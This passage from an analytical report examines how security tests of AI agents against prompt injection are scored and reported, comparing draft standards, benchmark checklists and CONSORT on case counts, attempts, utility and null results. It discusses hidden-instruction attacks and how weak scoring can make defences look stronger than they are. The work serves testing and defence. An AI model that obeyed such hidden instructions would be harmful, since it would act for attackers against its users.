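This average can mask a complete failure to resist instructions hidden in outside content. Three metrics directly concern such instructions: one for pages and documents, one for search results and one for responses from other software. With equal weights, an agent that failed every case on these three and passed everything else would score 96. The draft also allows a low-risk rating only if the agent has no medium-risk or high-risk defects, so this agent's rating would depend on how seriously the tester judged the failure.

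Testers can also change the weights to suit the type of agent, the business or the regulations. Suppose an agent scores 90, 50, 85 and 80 in the four groups. With equal weights its total is 76, which is in the medium-risk range. If the tester gives the second group a weight of 10% and the others 30% each, the total rises to 81.5, which is in the low-risk range. The second set of weights may be justified, but readers need to see the weights and know whether the tester chose them before seeing the results. The draft doesn't list the weights among the information to disclose.

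None of the 55 metrics measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. An agent that promptly refused to read anything would pass every case on the metric for hidden instructions. Han and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, but their formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If an attacker succeeds once in 100 tries at a case, a tester could therefore record either one failed case or 99 passes and one failure.

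The treatment of broken runs shows how much a scoring rule matters. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model software rejected all 400 requests. Three scoring rules would give three results:

| Rule | Treatment of a run with no response | Result for the 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | The attack failed | 0% attack success |
| Han and colleagues | The agent failed the test | 0% pass rate |
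| AMTSO | Inconclusive | No result |

Although the model never received a request, the agent looks perfectly secure under the first rule and completely insecure under the second. Only the third rule gives an accurate account of what happened. Counting late responses as failures discourages vendors from submitting agents that stall under attack, but counting them separately would do the same without mixing them with hijacks.

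### Guidance on AI evaluations in general

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, has published broader guidance on evaluating AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026, which was open for comment until 31 March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks of language models and agents, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

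A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, recommends estimating uncertainty with a type of statistical model that can allow for some test items being harder than others. This often gives a more precise estimate of the uncertainty than current methods. The approach suits tests with many runs of each scenario, but the document's examples come from 22 models on three general benchmarks, none of which tests attacks on agents.

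In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft evaluation framework, AI 200-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), also a draft, followed on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, which is a different question from whether an attacker can redirect an agent.

*Best Practice* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and gives advice to independent evaluators. It was published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include government bodies from nine countries and the EU. It does not cover red-team tests, agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

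Under one of those practices, evaluators who refine a test as they go should document each version, what they changed and why, and how the results changed. This is closer to a rule on reporting every arm than anything in the AMTSO draft, although it concerns prompts and scoring methods. If developers applied it to defences, they would list their earlier configurations, which AMTSO doesn't request.

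The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample. In a security test, this could reveal a faulty automated scorer before its errors make a defence look more or less effective than it is.

### The guidelines side by side

For agent evaluations, the network refers readers to work by Zhu and colleagues, who published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025. The checklist covers whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to test, whether the scoring recognises success correctly, and whether the benchmark's developers report its flaws. It also calls for results for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing, which would show whether inaction earns a perfect score on a security benchmark.

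CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, shows what a more mature standard looks like. Its 2025 edition has 30 items and a diagram that accounts for every participant, from enrolment to analysis. The table compares these documents on seven kinds of information:

| Information | AMTSO, June draft | Han and colleagues | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
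| Benchmark identity | Product, agent, model and origin of scenarios | Target, environment and limits of the test | What the benchmark measures, with open data and code | Registration, protocol and details of each treatment |
| Case counts | Scenarios in each category | Needed for the formula, but not listed for disclosure | No specific item | Participants assigned, treated and analysed in each group |
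| Attempts | Spread of results over repeated runs; no attack budget | Not requested | No specific item | No equivalent; treatment as actually delivered |
| Utility cost | False positives; other effects where measured | Not requested | No specific item | Harms in each group |
| All arms | Only the configuration tested | Not requested | Trivial agents and other baselines | Every group in the trial |
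| Null results | Not requested | Not requested | No specific item | Every planned main and secondary outcome |
| Uncertainty | Error margins, outside the minimum list | Not requested | Confidence intervals or similar | Size of each effect, with its precision |

CONSORT is the only one of the four that clearly asks for null results, but it applies to one trial at a time. A company could follow it fully in one article and leave another trial unpublished, as happened with 22 of the antidepressant trials. An equivalent checklist for agent security would reveal the failed arms of published tests, but not tests that developers never published.

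With a fixed list, a small team might spend time on items that don't affect its conclusion, and a report can satisfy every item with a weak attack. But the counts in this table take almost no extra work to report, because a tester needs them to calculate the percentage. Measuring utility and repeating attempts require more runs.

### Advice and obligations

The AMTSO guidelines are voluntary. They use "should" throughout, and in a notice of 19 June AMTSO (2026) described them as guidance and advice. AMTSO also has a separate testing standard with a formal compliance check. On 4 September AMTSO (2026) listed five new public notifications of tests and ten compliance reports on completed tests, with a number for each test. The notifications work somewhat like advance registration, because readers can see that a test is planned and look for its results. None of the 15 tests mentions AI agents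 in its title, as would be expected when AMTSO had approved the guidelines only that week.

The Internet-Draft is worded more strictly. For example, it states that operators "MUST" take a high-risk agent offline immediately. But it doesn't bind companies that haven't agreed to follow it, and it is a working document that expires on 6 January 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

CONSORT is also advice, although many medical journals make authors follow it. Some countries' laws separately require companies to register trials and report the results. Agent security has no comparable system of journal and legal requirements.

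The EU comes closest to having a binding rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test itself supports its conclusion), external validity (the results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

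A static test with 20 cases and no baseline would probably not meet those requirements. However, the requirements concern evaluation quality, and a company can give a regulator evidence without publishing it. The Code also deals with large-scale risks, so it may not cover an ordinary test of whether an agent leaks a bank statement.

Customers can also require disclosure by contract. A bank buying an agent could require the vendor to provide the AMTSO minimum report, along with the attack budget, benign utility and every configuration that reached the final test. Unlike a member of the public, the bank could refuse to buy if the vendor left something out.

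### What the reports contain

Anthropic discloses much more in some documents than in others. The system card for Claude Opus 5 is the most complete document discussed so far, and it includes a null result for the safeguard tested on Claude Mythos 5. The auto mode announcement omits confidence intervals and utility. The browser agent's help page, which is probably the document most of the agent's users will read, contains the least, giving little more than a percentage.

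A short report can still include the counts. If the help page's figure comes from the system card's browser test, the page could read "one success in 1,290 attempts, across 129 scenarios". That is about as short as the percentage, and it would let readers calculate the success rates per attempt and per scenario, along with their uncertainty.

Other developers leave out different things. Snyk, for instance, doesn't give the number of cases. Even when a paper is complete, a summary may leave out how much a defence reduces utility, as the news report on Multi-CaMeL did.

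When one table gives results for several companies' models, the results usually come from a single tester, so they don't show what each company discloses. Anthropic, for example, commissioned the comparison between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A company's own report may describe different safeguards and settings, so neither the table nor the report can replace the other.

### What surveys have counted

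In the most direct count of reporting practice, Shahriar and colleagues found that 19 of 66 attack papers (29%) reported utility under the same attack they tested. If the 66 were a random sample of attack papers, the share reporting utility could be anywhere from 19% to 41%. Papers about defences may report utility more often because keeping an agent useful is part of a defence's purpose.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers published up to April 2026, including 18 on defences and 13 on benchmarks. Its four main findings describe which threats researchers study and do not address whether their reports include utility, overhead or false alarms. Counting those items in the 18 defence papers would give only an imprecise estimate for the wider literature. For example, if 9 of the 18 reported utility, the 95% interval would run from 29%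 to 71%.

The survey found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, for example through an agent's memory. A low attack success rate on the benchmarks it covers is therefore of little use to a buyer judging an agent that remembers earlier conversations.

One person classified all the papers in the survey, which reports its count for each category as precise to within one paper at best. For January 2025 to April 2026, the survey gives a total of 44 papers in the text but 53 in the yearly counts. Having a second person classify a sample of the papers would show how much the results depend on individual judgement.

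Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that assessment methods are "often incomparable". Their abstract states this without a figure. The survey mainly covers agents that do security work, such as finding vulnerabilities, and treats attacks on agents as one of eleven applications. It supports a general concern about comparing agents but can't show how often tests of prompt-injection defences omit utility.

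A more useful survey would take every defence paper from a fixed period and record the seven items in the table above. Two people would classify each paper independently. If a paper reports no false positives, they would also need to establish whether its tests checked for them.

### Reasons for withholding details

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that securing agents involves trade-offs with usability, user friction and meaningful transparency. Some reasons for secrecy are sound. AMTSO, for example, advises testers to redact details that would reveal a new way to bypass a product, and to give the vendor a chance to fix the problem before publication.

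Han and colleagues warn that complete test data might reveal how much memory an agent has, how many tasks it can handle at once, or when it limits its use of tools. An attacker could use this to overload the agent. They therefore advise caution in releasing full data, and they rule out immediate public disclosure of newly discovered attack methods.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also says that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that developers have trained on them. These arguments justify withholding attack texts, unfixed weaknesses and some technical settings, but not the number of cases, attempts or lost tasks. Han and colleagues themselves warn that a score can mislead people who don't know what was tested, and they advise publishing the target, environment and limits with the score.

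Someone other than the vendor can still check details that have to stay private. AMTSO's draft advises laboratories to keep prompts, tool records and logs long enough for vendor review, disputes and independent verification "where appropriate", which leaves much to the laboratory's judgement. A vendor can examine the cases its product failed, but the draft gives a customer who doubts a favourable result no right to see the same records.
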